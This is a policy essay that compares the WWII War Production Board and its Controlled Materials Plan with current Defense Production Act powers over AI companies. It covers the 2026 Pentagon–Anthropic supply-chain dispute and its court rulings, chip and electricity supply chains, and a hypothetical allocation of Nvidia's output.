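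The economists won most of the argument. According to HistoryNet, the military conceded that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production", and Nelson accepted a new metal-allocation system that officers would help run. By 12 November the Army had cut its 1942 programme to $31 billion, about what industry delivered that year.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The board had already tried replacing ratings with the Production Requirements Plan, compulsory from mid-1942. Each metal-using factory reported its stocks, orders and needs directly to Washington, which then authorised its purchases for the next quarter. In theory this matched each plant's supply of copper to its supply of steel. But firms that made bolts or bearings seldom knew what their products ended up in, and critics feared that a lost form could shut a plant making a vital part for a bombsight.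 The Army also disliked the plan because it bypassed the Army's power over ratings.

Ferdinand Eberstadt, a banker who had chaired the Army-Navy Munitions Board, joined the WPB in September 1942 to fix this. He brought the rival groups together with British advisers, who were flown in to explain how their country allocated steel, and announced the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November. The plan controlled only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that almost everything else in a war economy depends on them. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), a set of instructions to industry, sets out the rules, which worked as follows.

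1. Each manufacturer drew up a bill of materials for its product. This listed the weight of each metal needed, including scrap, and how many months before delivery the metal had to arrive. The main contractor collected the same figures from its subcontractors.
2. A claimant agency, meaning a government body with its own production programme, used the bills to work out its needs for a coming quarter. The War and Navy Departments were claimants, and so was the WPB's own Office of Civilian Supply.
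3. The Requirements Committee set the claims beside the expected supply. Its chairman, a WPB official, cut them until they fitted.
4. Each agency received a fixed quantity of each metal and had to shrink its programmes to match.
5. The agency divided its quantity among its main contractors. They kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors, who did the same further down the chain.
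6. Firms used these allotments to buy from the mills. Ratings no longer decided who got the three metals, since every approved allotment was equally valid.

If a tank needs 30 tonnes of steel and the Army wants 1,000 tanks in a quarter, it claims 30,000 tonnes. If the committee allows 24,000, the Army can build 800 tanks, or it can build all 1,000 by using steel meant for its trucks. Army officers, who know more about fighting than the WPB does, make that choice. They cannot take the Navy's steel, because the board tracks each agency's allotment and no agency can exceed its own.

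*Coordinating the War Agencies*, a later chapter of the Budget Bureau's history, compares the old system to many agencies writing cheques on a single bank account. The plan also gave contractors a reason to be honest with their customers, since an agency that overstated the steel in a tank would have a weaker case for more ships or trucks. Claims were still inflated, and WPB staff spent much of their time reducing them.

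Many common parts did not fit the chain, because a part such as an electric motor might go into a ship, a lathe or a refrigerator, and its maker could not wait for allotments from every customer. The plan listed these goods as Class B products, and the board's industry divisions allotted metal for them directly. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) lists fourteen claimants, up from seven in November 1942, as agencies for housing, oil, transport and other civilian needs joined the Army and Navy.

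The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July. By then the worst shortages had moved from metals to components. A shipyard could have all its steel but no valves, and allotting metal did not determine who got the next valve. Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, oversaw production schedules at the WPB, and in February 1943 the board began to approve and freeze delivery dates for the scarcest parts. In June it introduced a more ambitious scheme to trace each component to its final product, but it dropped most of the scheme early in 1944 because the paperwork had become unworkable.

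Some officials preferred to give one person sweeping powers over a single scarce product. After Japan cut off almost all natural rubber in early 1942, Roosevelt's administration appointed a Rubber Director, William Jeffers, to build a synthetic rubber industry. Production rose from about 22,000 tons in 1942 to 753,000 in 1944. But Jeffers' plants needed the same valves and compressors as escort ships and aviation fuel refineries, so when he succeeded in pushing his programme, he delayed others. He eventually had to manage with 43.6 per cent of what he had asked for, according to Time's *Struggle for Power*.

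### The armed services and the office above the board

Nelson could have taken over military buying but refused, arguing that a new purchasing agency would slow production and that he could not recruit the staff for it. Senator Harry Truman's investigating committee considered this his central mistake, because the armed services went on signing contracts and the WPB had to deal with the consequences. Gropman largely agrees, and adds that Roosevelt never gave Nelson firm support against his rivals.

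The Army wanted to control the wider economy as well as its own contracts. In May 1942 Somervell sent Nelson a plan to put the WPB under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nelson replied that production was his responsibility, much as military battles were the chiefs'. The conflict continued in the newspapers and inside the board, where Eberstadt had the Army's backing and Wilson did not. When Nelson moved several divisions from Eberstadt to Wilson in February 1943, the services protested. A newspaper report from the time, *Production in U.S*, quotes Nelson as saying "I am fighting for my life" against their demands to abolish the board. He dismissed Eberstadt that month, weeks before the Controlled Materials Plan began operating.

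Personalities only partly explain the conflict. Dividing steel between bombers and tanks partly determines how a war is fought, and Nelson would have become something close to a commander-in-chief if he had used all his powers. Yet he and his staff did not know the strategic plans. They could point out that the Army had ordered more bombs than its planes could carry, but could hardly refuse a project that a general called necessary. The War Department used scarce materials on the Canol oil pipeline in northern Canada without considering cheaper ways of supplying the fuel, and the WPB was in no position to stop it.

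Roosevelt responded by creating the Office of War Mobilization on 27 May 1943 under James Byrnes, a former senator who had left the Supreme Court to manage price controls. Byrnes worked from the White House with an initial staff of ten, while the WPB had 20,000. He left the agencies to do their own work and ruled on their disputes. When the Army refused to show supply data to his reviewers, he said he would take the matter to the president, and the Army gave in. The Navy resisted for months, but Roosevelt passed its complaints to Byrnes to answer. Byrnes had little more formal authority than Nelson, but everyone knew the president would uphold Byrnes's decisions.

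### Output, productivity and the board's share of the credit

War spending rose from less than 2 per cent of American national output in 1939 to 40 per cent in 1944. Annual aircraft production grew from 5,865 to 96,379 over the same years, and American factories made 29,500 tanks in 1943 alone. Gross national product grew by 52 per cent, enough for consumer spending to rise as well, which it did in no other country at war.

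American factories made much more during the war because they used many more people and machines, but they used them less efficiently than before. Field (2023), in *The Decline of US Manufacturing Productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about 11 per cent altogether. His finding contradicts favourable accounts that treat the wartime output figures as proof of what good organisation can do. It also contradicts some economists, among them Robert Gordon in 2016, who have gone further and argued that wartime mass production laid the foundations of postwar prosperity.

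Field blames the fall in wartime productivity on sudden changes in what factories made, the loss of materials such as rubber, and shortages that led firms to hoard metal, parts and sometimes workers, which left other plants idle. Wartime productivity is hard to measure because making cars is hard to compare with making bombers. Field therefore also compared 1941 with 1948, when the mix of products had largely returned to normal, and found that productivity had still fallen by 1.4 per cent a year.

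His result is compatible with the well-known accounts of firms learning on the job. The cost of a four-engined bomber fell from $15.18 to $4.82 a pound during the war, so firms clearly improved at making particular weapons. But they began from a very low level, and much of what they learned was of little use after 1945. Falling productivity also doesn't show that the mobilisation failed on its own terms, because a government at war will accept waste to get weapons a year earlier. It does count against the claim that the controls made industry efficient, and firms hoarded partly in response to the rating system.

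The timing of the growth also suggests limits to the board's role. The Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) points out that manufacturing output had already doubled between 1938 and 1941, before the WPB existed. Monthly war production and construction then rose from under $1.5 billion to almost $5 billion between Pearl Harbor and the autumn of 1942, while money was unlimited and the rating system was breaking down. At the peak in late 1943, with the Controlled Materials Plan in full force, military production was about $5.2 billion a month. The 1942 figure includes the building of plants and camps, so weapons output grew more after 1942 than the totals imply, but most of the increase still came before the board had a working system.

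Idle labour made that climb possible. Unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944, while manufacturing employment grew by more than 60 per cent. Gropman denies there was any production miracle, and notes that industrial output rose by 45 per cent from 1941 to 1944, not much more than the 38 per cent rise from 1921 to 1924. His comparison is a little unfair to the wartime managers, since only the earlier period began at the bottom of a slump.

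Money and spare capacity therefore probably explain most of the increase in volume up to late 1942. The board's clearest contribution in that period was to halt civilian production, because carmakers with plenty of customers had shown little wish to stop on their own. Allocation became important later. The Budget Bureau's historians thought that simple priorities stopped working once the war absorbed about 20 per cent of the economy, and after that point one programme could grow only by taking metal or parts from another. No one can say how much output the Controlled Materials Plan added, because there is no comparable case without it. It did end the worst of the competition for metal, and the cuts that came before it stopped the services from ordering things that nobody could build. A body directing an industry already at full capacity would face the harder problem of allocation from the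 start.

The Hamiltonian Journal essay credits the War Production Board (WPB) with about $185 billion of armaments and proposes a National AGI Consortium based partly on it. The consortium would have a governing board with a majority from private firms, and could not pick commercial winners. WPB officials did so every quarter, and told whole industries to stop selling their main products. Without such powers, the consortium would resemble the Advisory Commission of 1940 more than the WPB.

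## The legal powers to direct AI companies today

The War Production Board could stop a whole industry because Congress had given Roosevelt emergency powers to allocate scarce materials. Those powers expired after the war. When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Congress rebuilt much of the system within three months by passing the Defense Production Act (DPA). The DPA is still the main statute under which a president can give orders to private industry without seeking new authority from Congress.

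### The Defense Production Act title by title

The act began with seven titles. Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, as the Korean War was ending.

| Title | Subject | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority ratings and allocations | In force |
| II | Requisition of materials, equipment and plants | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Finance for production | In force |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
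| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on consumer and property credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, information gathering, voluntary agreements | In force |

Of the powers the Defense Production Act no longer grants, the power to requisition property matters most for AI. A president can no longer use the act to take a data centre or a model's weights, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

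Title I contains two powers of very different strength. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls the first queue-jumping. An AI laboratory that received a rated order would have to serve the government first, with the same product everyone else gets. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The act protects a cloud provider from damages claims if a rated order delays its service to a commercial customer. Priority orders probably suit hardware better than models, and the Pentagon has reportedly discussed using the act on Nvidia.

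The second power is much broader. The president can make any capable firm accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks appropriate for national defence. The wording closely follows the 1942 statute behind the War Production Board's stop orders. Officials used the power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, and the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Otherwise, presidents have hardly used it since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

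Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president lend, guarantee loans, subsidise, buy goods and promise to buy them later. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 fiscal year, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Private American investors put roughly eight times that total into AI in 2024. Title III money could therefore add little to an AI laboratory's budget, though it might pay for a factory that makes electrical transformers. The main spending section, 303, requires an act of Congress for projects above $50 million, but the president can waive this requirement in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall, and presidents regularly do. In July 2025 the Defense Department relied on section 303 when it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred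 stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, although the section does not mention shares.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act defines national defence to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president would have little trouble applying this definition to frontier AI. It also provides for voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate at the government's request and gain a defence against antitrust suits. AI laboratories could use one to share security information, or perhaps to slow development together. The president can also demand reports and records from any person, and inspect premises and property, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. Anyone who refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for an AI company, but also up to a year in prison.

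### The September 2026 deadline and the bill to rewrite the act

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has done so at least 53 times. It has sometimes been late, and the powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025.

The act was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. In a stopgap budget bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaced that date with 11 December. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), the Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September. President Trump signed it the next day. At the start of December, the act was again days from expiring.

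A longer renewal was waiting in the House. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which the Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to none in April, would extend the powers to September 2031. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. It would change the act in several ways that bear on AI:

- The president could use the Title I priority powers only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.
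- The fund that pays for Title III could carry over $2 billion a year instead of $750 million. Section 303 projects above the threshold would no longer need an act of Congress, but the president would also lose the power to waive the remaining conditions.
- The government could not use the act to acquire shares if that left it holding 15 per cent or more of a company.
- A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study how AI, semiconductors and other fields affect national defence.
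- A reserve of volunteers with "unique expertise" could train with the government and work for it in an emergency.

The emergency condition is a weak limit on the president because he declares national emergencies himself, but it would still force him to do so publicly before threatening a company with Title I. The volunteer reserve could matter more. A government short of AI specialists could use it to recruit staff from AI laboratories, much as Nelson recruited executives for a dollar a year, with the same risk of favouritism.

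### Munitions, gas and oil in 2026

In 2026 the administration used the act mainly to pay producers. For the 2027 fiscal year the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding, more than twice what Congress had provided since 2020. The request included $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $6.4 billion for strategic materials. The stopgap law holds most programmes at 2026 levels and bars the department from starting new production, leaving little room for such an increase before 11 December.

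The administration moved faster on energy. In April Trump declared natural gas pipelines, storage and processing essential to national defence, one of a series of energy determinations, and waived the usual section 303 requirements each time. On 22 October he took a similar step for oil. The memorandum covered exploration, production and refining but named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The administration promised lower fuel prices, but the experts in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) were sceptical. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that funds under the Act were going to projects Republicans favoured, most recently a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

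In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Grabow writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes most industrial policy, but the events of 2026 support the point about the law's breadth. A president who can call a petrol shortage a defence matter can certainly call AI one. These energy measures are much weaker evidence about the power to compel companies, since a company has no reason to sue over a subsidy it wants.

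### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to compelling an AI company in February 2026. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not ready to be used safely for either, according to Judge Rita Lin's summary in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

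In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept, warning that he would invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the later appeal ruling's chronology, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

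Hegseth then turned to a different kind of power, and the government tried to cut Anthropic off instead of forcing it to supply the military. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The NSA, part of the same department, was reportedly using Mythos in June, well within that period.

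The designation rested on two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. The California case (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*) concerned a defence procurement law, and Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because it arose under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On 8 April three judges of that court refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy 2026, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*). They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

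Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August, calling the government's evidence "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them, and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred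 Claude from a military operation then under way overseas. The majority rejected the free speech claim because it thought the department had acted over an essential contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading fits the ordinary meaning better, since most people would take a supply-chain risk to be something like a hidden back door. The majority's practical worry is still reasonable. A commander in the middle of an operation may care little whether software stops working because of sabotage or because of a published policy.

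On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key terms when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, a small number to base a forecast on. Both rulings stand until the court decides. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the designation she reviewed, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 law.

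### Could the act have compelled Anthropic?

Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no judge has ruled on it. The day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, Rozenshtein argued that the legality of using the DPA depends on what the government demands. It could ask for Claude as Anthropic already sells it, for Claude without the contractual prohibitions, or for a version retrained to remove its safeguards.

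The existing product is the easy case. The government can demand priority access to it, and neither side disputed that.

Whether the government could force a change in contract terms is a harder question. The government would argue that Claude without the prohibitions is the same model, with the same weights, under a different contract. It could also rely on the allocation power, under which the president may set conditions. Anthropic would answer that its usage policy is part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is demanding a new product. The act is unclear on whether a company must supply something it does not make. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have assumed that it must, but Baker replies that Congress should have stated so large a power explicitly. Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine,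 under which courts doubt that vague wording gives the executive vast powers. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

Commerce Department regulations partly support the company. A firm may normally reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its established terms of sale. But the department can direct otherwise, so the executive can remove this protection at will. Rozenshtein thought that neither side was certain to win and that the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favoured the government.

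A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could still argue from the text of the DPA, which defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein counters with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, saying Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly authorises compulsion, than the FBI had under a general statute about court orders. Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that the First Amendment bars the state from forcing it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected speech, but several justices questioned how far the principle goes.

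The D.C. Circuit's later findings make the distinction between contract terms and training a bigger problem for the government. If Claude itself refused tasks that military users requested, deleting two clauses from a contract would not have given the Pentagon a fully obedient model. The Pentagon would also have needed the model retrained, and the government's legal case for ordering that is weakest. Laboratories sometimes keep internal versions with fewer safeguards for testing. The legal case for ordering a company to hand over one of those would fall between the other two, since the model exists but the company does not supply it to customers.

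The supply-chain designation also makes a DPA order harder to justify. The government would have to argue that Claude was so important to national defence that Anthropic must provide it, but it has since persuaded an appeals court that having Claude in military systems is a security risk. A lawyer could reconcile the two positions by saying that only the restricted version is dangerous, though a judge would certainly ask about the conflict.

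### Reports, early access and the restriction on Fable 5

President Biden had already applied the DPA to AI, in a much milder way. His October 2023 order used the information power in Title VII to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold above any model known at the time. The companies also had to describe how they protected the weights.

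Republicans called the reporting duty overreach. Their best legal argument was that the act lets the president collect information only to administer the act itself, and Biden was not issuing priority-rated orders for AI models or financing their production. The government could reply that it has to ask companies beforehand to know what they could do in an emergency. No court had settled the question when Trump revoked the order. The revocation left the statute unchanged, so a later president could restore the reporting duty by executive order as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

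Under Trump's own order of June 2026, officials request more, namely early access to the models themselves, but the arrangement is voluntary, so a laboratory that declines breaks no law. It might still lose government business, and the Anthropic dispute has shown how far officials may go with a supplier that annoys them. Making early access compulsory under the DPA would require a broad reading of Title VII. The power to inspect "property" might cover running tests on a model inside a laboratory, but its wording does not mention making the laboratory wait before it sells the model.

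The government wanted the temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5 to limit access to a finished commercial model, but nobody had settled who had the authority to impose it. Existing law offers several possible sources of authority, but none fits well. Export controls can keep software from foreigners, including foreign nationals inside the United States, but do not stop sales to Americans. Emergency economic powers require a foreign interest in the transaction. The allocation clause of the Defense Production Act is broad enough on its face, and the War Production Board used its wartime predecessor to stop car sales, but the Board was saving steel for tanks. A government that restricts a model because it is dangerous is not saving it for another use, and would struggle to call software scarce when a company can copy it at almost no cost. It might do better to allocate the chips that run the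 model, because those are scarce.

Companies in Anthropic's position have strong reasons to cooperate even without a clear legal duty. They depend on the government for permits and contracts, and they would not want to be blamed for an attack carried out with their model.

### What the courts have not decided

No court has ruled on whether Title I can force an AI company to change its terms of sale or retrain a model, or on whether a president can stop an American company from selling a finished model to other Americans. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling gives limited guidance on either question, even if it survives a rehearing. Katsas wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks, but that case was about which products the military itself uses, and courts usually give the government more freedom to refuse a supplier than to compel one.

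Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might get within days. If the government's order required retraining a model, even a few days could be too long, because the company could not easily recover a version without safeguards once it had handed it over. A court would also have to consider whether forcing a company to work on a model amounts to taking private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

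The government may prefer to leave the law uncertain. Baker observes that having a power available can be enough to get a result by negotiation. When Hegseth made his threat, other leading laboratories had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The threat did not work on Anthropic, which was willing to lose the contract and go to court. A smaller company, or one that earned more of its revenue from government work, might well have signed.

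## Directing chips, data centres and electricity

Anthropic had to answer the Pentagon because it is an American company, but many of the firms that make AI hardware are foreign. Taiwanese factories use Dutch machines to make accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. These chips usually carry South Korean memory and often go into American data centres that each use as much electricity as a city. The US government can decide who receives the chips far more easily than it can get more of them made.

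### The hardware chain

The table sets out the supply chain in order, from the machines that print chips to the grid connection. The waiting times for turbines, transformers and grid connections are from 2025.

| Link | Main suppliers | Lead time | What an American order could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Over a year | Parts that ASML makes in California |
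| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | Three months or more per batch, several years for a new factory | Factories in Arizona, Texas and Oregon |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Short into 2027 | Micron |
| Advanced packaging and substrates | TSMC, SPIL and Kinsus (Taiwan), Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea), Amkor (US) | New capacity due in 2027 and 2028 | Amkor, which packages mostly in Asia |
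| Accelerators | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and Google with Broadcom (US) | Depends on the links above | The order books of all these firms |
| Servers | Foxconn (Taiwan), Dell and Supermicro (US) | Two weeks to a year | American makers and plants in the US |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova (US), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) | Three to seven years | GE Vernova and foreign firms' American plants |
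| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy (Switzerland), Siemens Energy (Germany), HD Hyundai Electric (South Korea) | Two to four years | American plants, which meet a minority of demand |
| Sites and grid connections | American utilities and developers | Often several years | Nearly everything, though states and localities share the authority |

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The US government has pressed the Dutch government to keep these machines out of China. It could also hold up the light sources that ASML builds in San Diego, but neither measure would increase production of the machines.

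TSMC makes nearly all the leading accelerators. Nvidia said in November 2026 that its newest system, Vera Rubin, relied on two of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes and on CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processor and memory into one unit. Capacity for advanced manufacturing and for CoWoS was already scarce in July, when *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described orders spilling over to other factories and packaging firms. American law reaches TSMC's Arizona plants, but in 2025 the AI chips made there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

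In the autumn of 2026, the main limit on the supply of AI chips was high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only three companies make it. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reports that Nvidia called memory its biggest constraint, with prices higher than it had expected and still rising. Nvidia forecast 70 per cent revenue growth for the next year and said customers wanted enough chips to double its revenue, which leaves more than $100 billion of demand unmet. Micron, one of the three memory makers, would have to obey an order from the American government, but it supplies a minority of this memory and makes much of its output in Taiwan and Japan.

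A priority rating binds only suppliers under American jurisdiction. Nvidia could pass one on to Micron, which would have to honour it, but SK Hynix could treat it as a request. The Pentagon has arrangements with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea under which those governments encourage their firms to put American defence orders first, but compliance is voluntary. Washington could also threaten to impose tariffs or to withhold the American tools that every advanced chip factory uses. Threatening to withhold tools is nearly useless to a government that wants more chips, because carrying out the threat would reduce production.

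Officials who directed Nvidia's sales would benefit from the production capacity it has already reserved in Taiwan and South Korea, without needing any authority there. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar agreements that cover nearly every stage of production. The extra capacity is slow to arrive, though. Kinsus, which makes the substrates on which chips are mounted, plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia more than three and a half times, but it will start production only in the second half of 2027 and aims to reach the full increase in the third quarter of 2028.

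### Turbines, transformers and the grid

AI accelerators need electricity to run. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the AI chips it tracked would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding the overheads of servers and buildings. That is about twice New York City's average consumption. Manufacturers have since added chips at an increasing rate.

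Many developers want to generate power from gas on site because they cannot wait for a grid connection. Three firms make most of the world's large gas turbines. One of them, GE Vernova, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or four years of production at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026. Large transformers also take years to get. The United States imports most of them, and only one American company makes the special steel for their cores. A grid connection needs its own studies, new lines and often a new substation.

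Priority ratings suit electricity supply better than any other part of the chain. Turbines are few and large, an American firm makes many of them, and the queue is so long that moving up it saves years. If a rated order gave a data centre a utility's 2027 delivery slot and the utility had to wait until 2030, the data centre would have power three years sooner, but the country would have no more turbines. The utility's customers would face higher bills or a less reliable supply.

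### Emergency powers for data-centre electricity

One of the government's two main emergency powers over electricity is the Defense Production Act, whose first section also lets the president allocate materials, equipment and services to maximise domestic energy supplies. In January 2001, during California's power crisis, the government used the act to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a utility close to bankruptcy.

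Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and grids to make temporary connections in an emergency. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it does not need regular renewal by Congress. The Energy Department used it from May 2025 to keep an old coal plant in Michigan open past its closing date, renewing the order every 90 days. Such an order can free up electricity within days, but only from existing plants. The department has also used the power to put other users ahead of data centres, letting grid operators call on the centres' backup generators during a winter storm in January 2026.

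Neither power lets officials simply assign electricity to a data centre. States regulate retail electricity service and decide where most power lines go, and a state commission could object if a federal order raised household bills. Building on federal land avoids some of these disputes, and in July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for data centres and power plants.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wanted to go further. In a 2025 submission on the administration's AI Action Plan, it proposed using Title I of the act to speed up data-centre components and Title III to help finance new power plants. It pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while American electricity output had barely grown since 2008. It also recommended "Special Compute Zones" on federal land for clusters of more than 5 gigawatts, and emergency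 construction powers for the Defense Department's data centres. Those construction powers require a declared national emergency that calls for the use of the armed forces. President Trump said he had met this condition in 2019, when he used the powers to build a border wall.

The "Data Center Czar" proposed by the Foundation for American Innovation resembles the Rubber Director of 1942, whose plants competed with escort ships for valves. The czar's data centres would similarly compete with hospitals, factories and military bases for transformers.

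The administration has so far divided the authority among departments. According to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a September order lets the secretaries of the interior, commerce and energy independently use the act's priority and allocation powers over energy. Energy disputes between Interior and Energy go to the National Energy Dominance Council, and also to the National Security Council if they affect defence infrastructure. The order announced no specific allocations or projects. If the three departments rate orders for the same turbines, they could repeat the rating inflation of 1942.

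### An illustrative allocation of one quarter's accelerators

The following example is hypothetical. It divides one quarter of Nvidia's output as the War Production Board divided steel under the Controlled Materials Plan.

The supply figure comes from Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment, including accelerators, networking gear and other chips. This section treats that total as 100 units, so one unit is worth about $1.08 billion.

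The starting shares are based on an estimate by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The example leaves China out because Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre compute there in its next forecast, so American buyers would get 80 units and everyone else 20. It treats all foreign buyers as allies, although some are not, and counts military use as part of commercial cloud before the order.

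Nvidia's forecasts imply private demand of about 118 units for every 100 it can supply, with 94 from American buyers and 24 from allies. The armed forces' claim of 5 units and the national project's claim of 30 are assumptions, as is the division in the fourth column.

| Claimant | Units without an order | Units claimed | Units allocated | Change in deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 0 | 5 | 5 | +5 |
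| National project | 0 | 30 | 25 | +25 |
| Commercial cloud | 80 | 94 | 56 | −24 (30 per cent) |
| Allies | 20 | 24 | 14 | −6 (30 per cent) |
| Total | 100 | 153 | 100 | 0 |

The armed forces receive all the equipment they asked for, worth about $5.4 billion. They might not be able to use it promptly, because classified work needs secure buildings and staff with security clearances as well as chips.

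The project gets chips worth about $27 billion, five-sixths of its claim. In 2025 Jensen Huang told investors that a gigawatt of data centre contained roughly $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. At that price the project would need almost 0.8 gigawatts for this quarter's chips, around a seventh of New York City's average consumption, though it would need less at 2026 prices. It would need as much again for the next quarter's delivery. A project with no site ready would have to store the chips or run them in somebody else's data centre.

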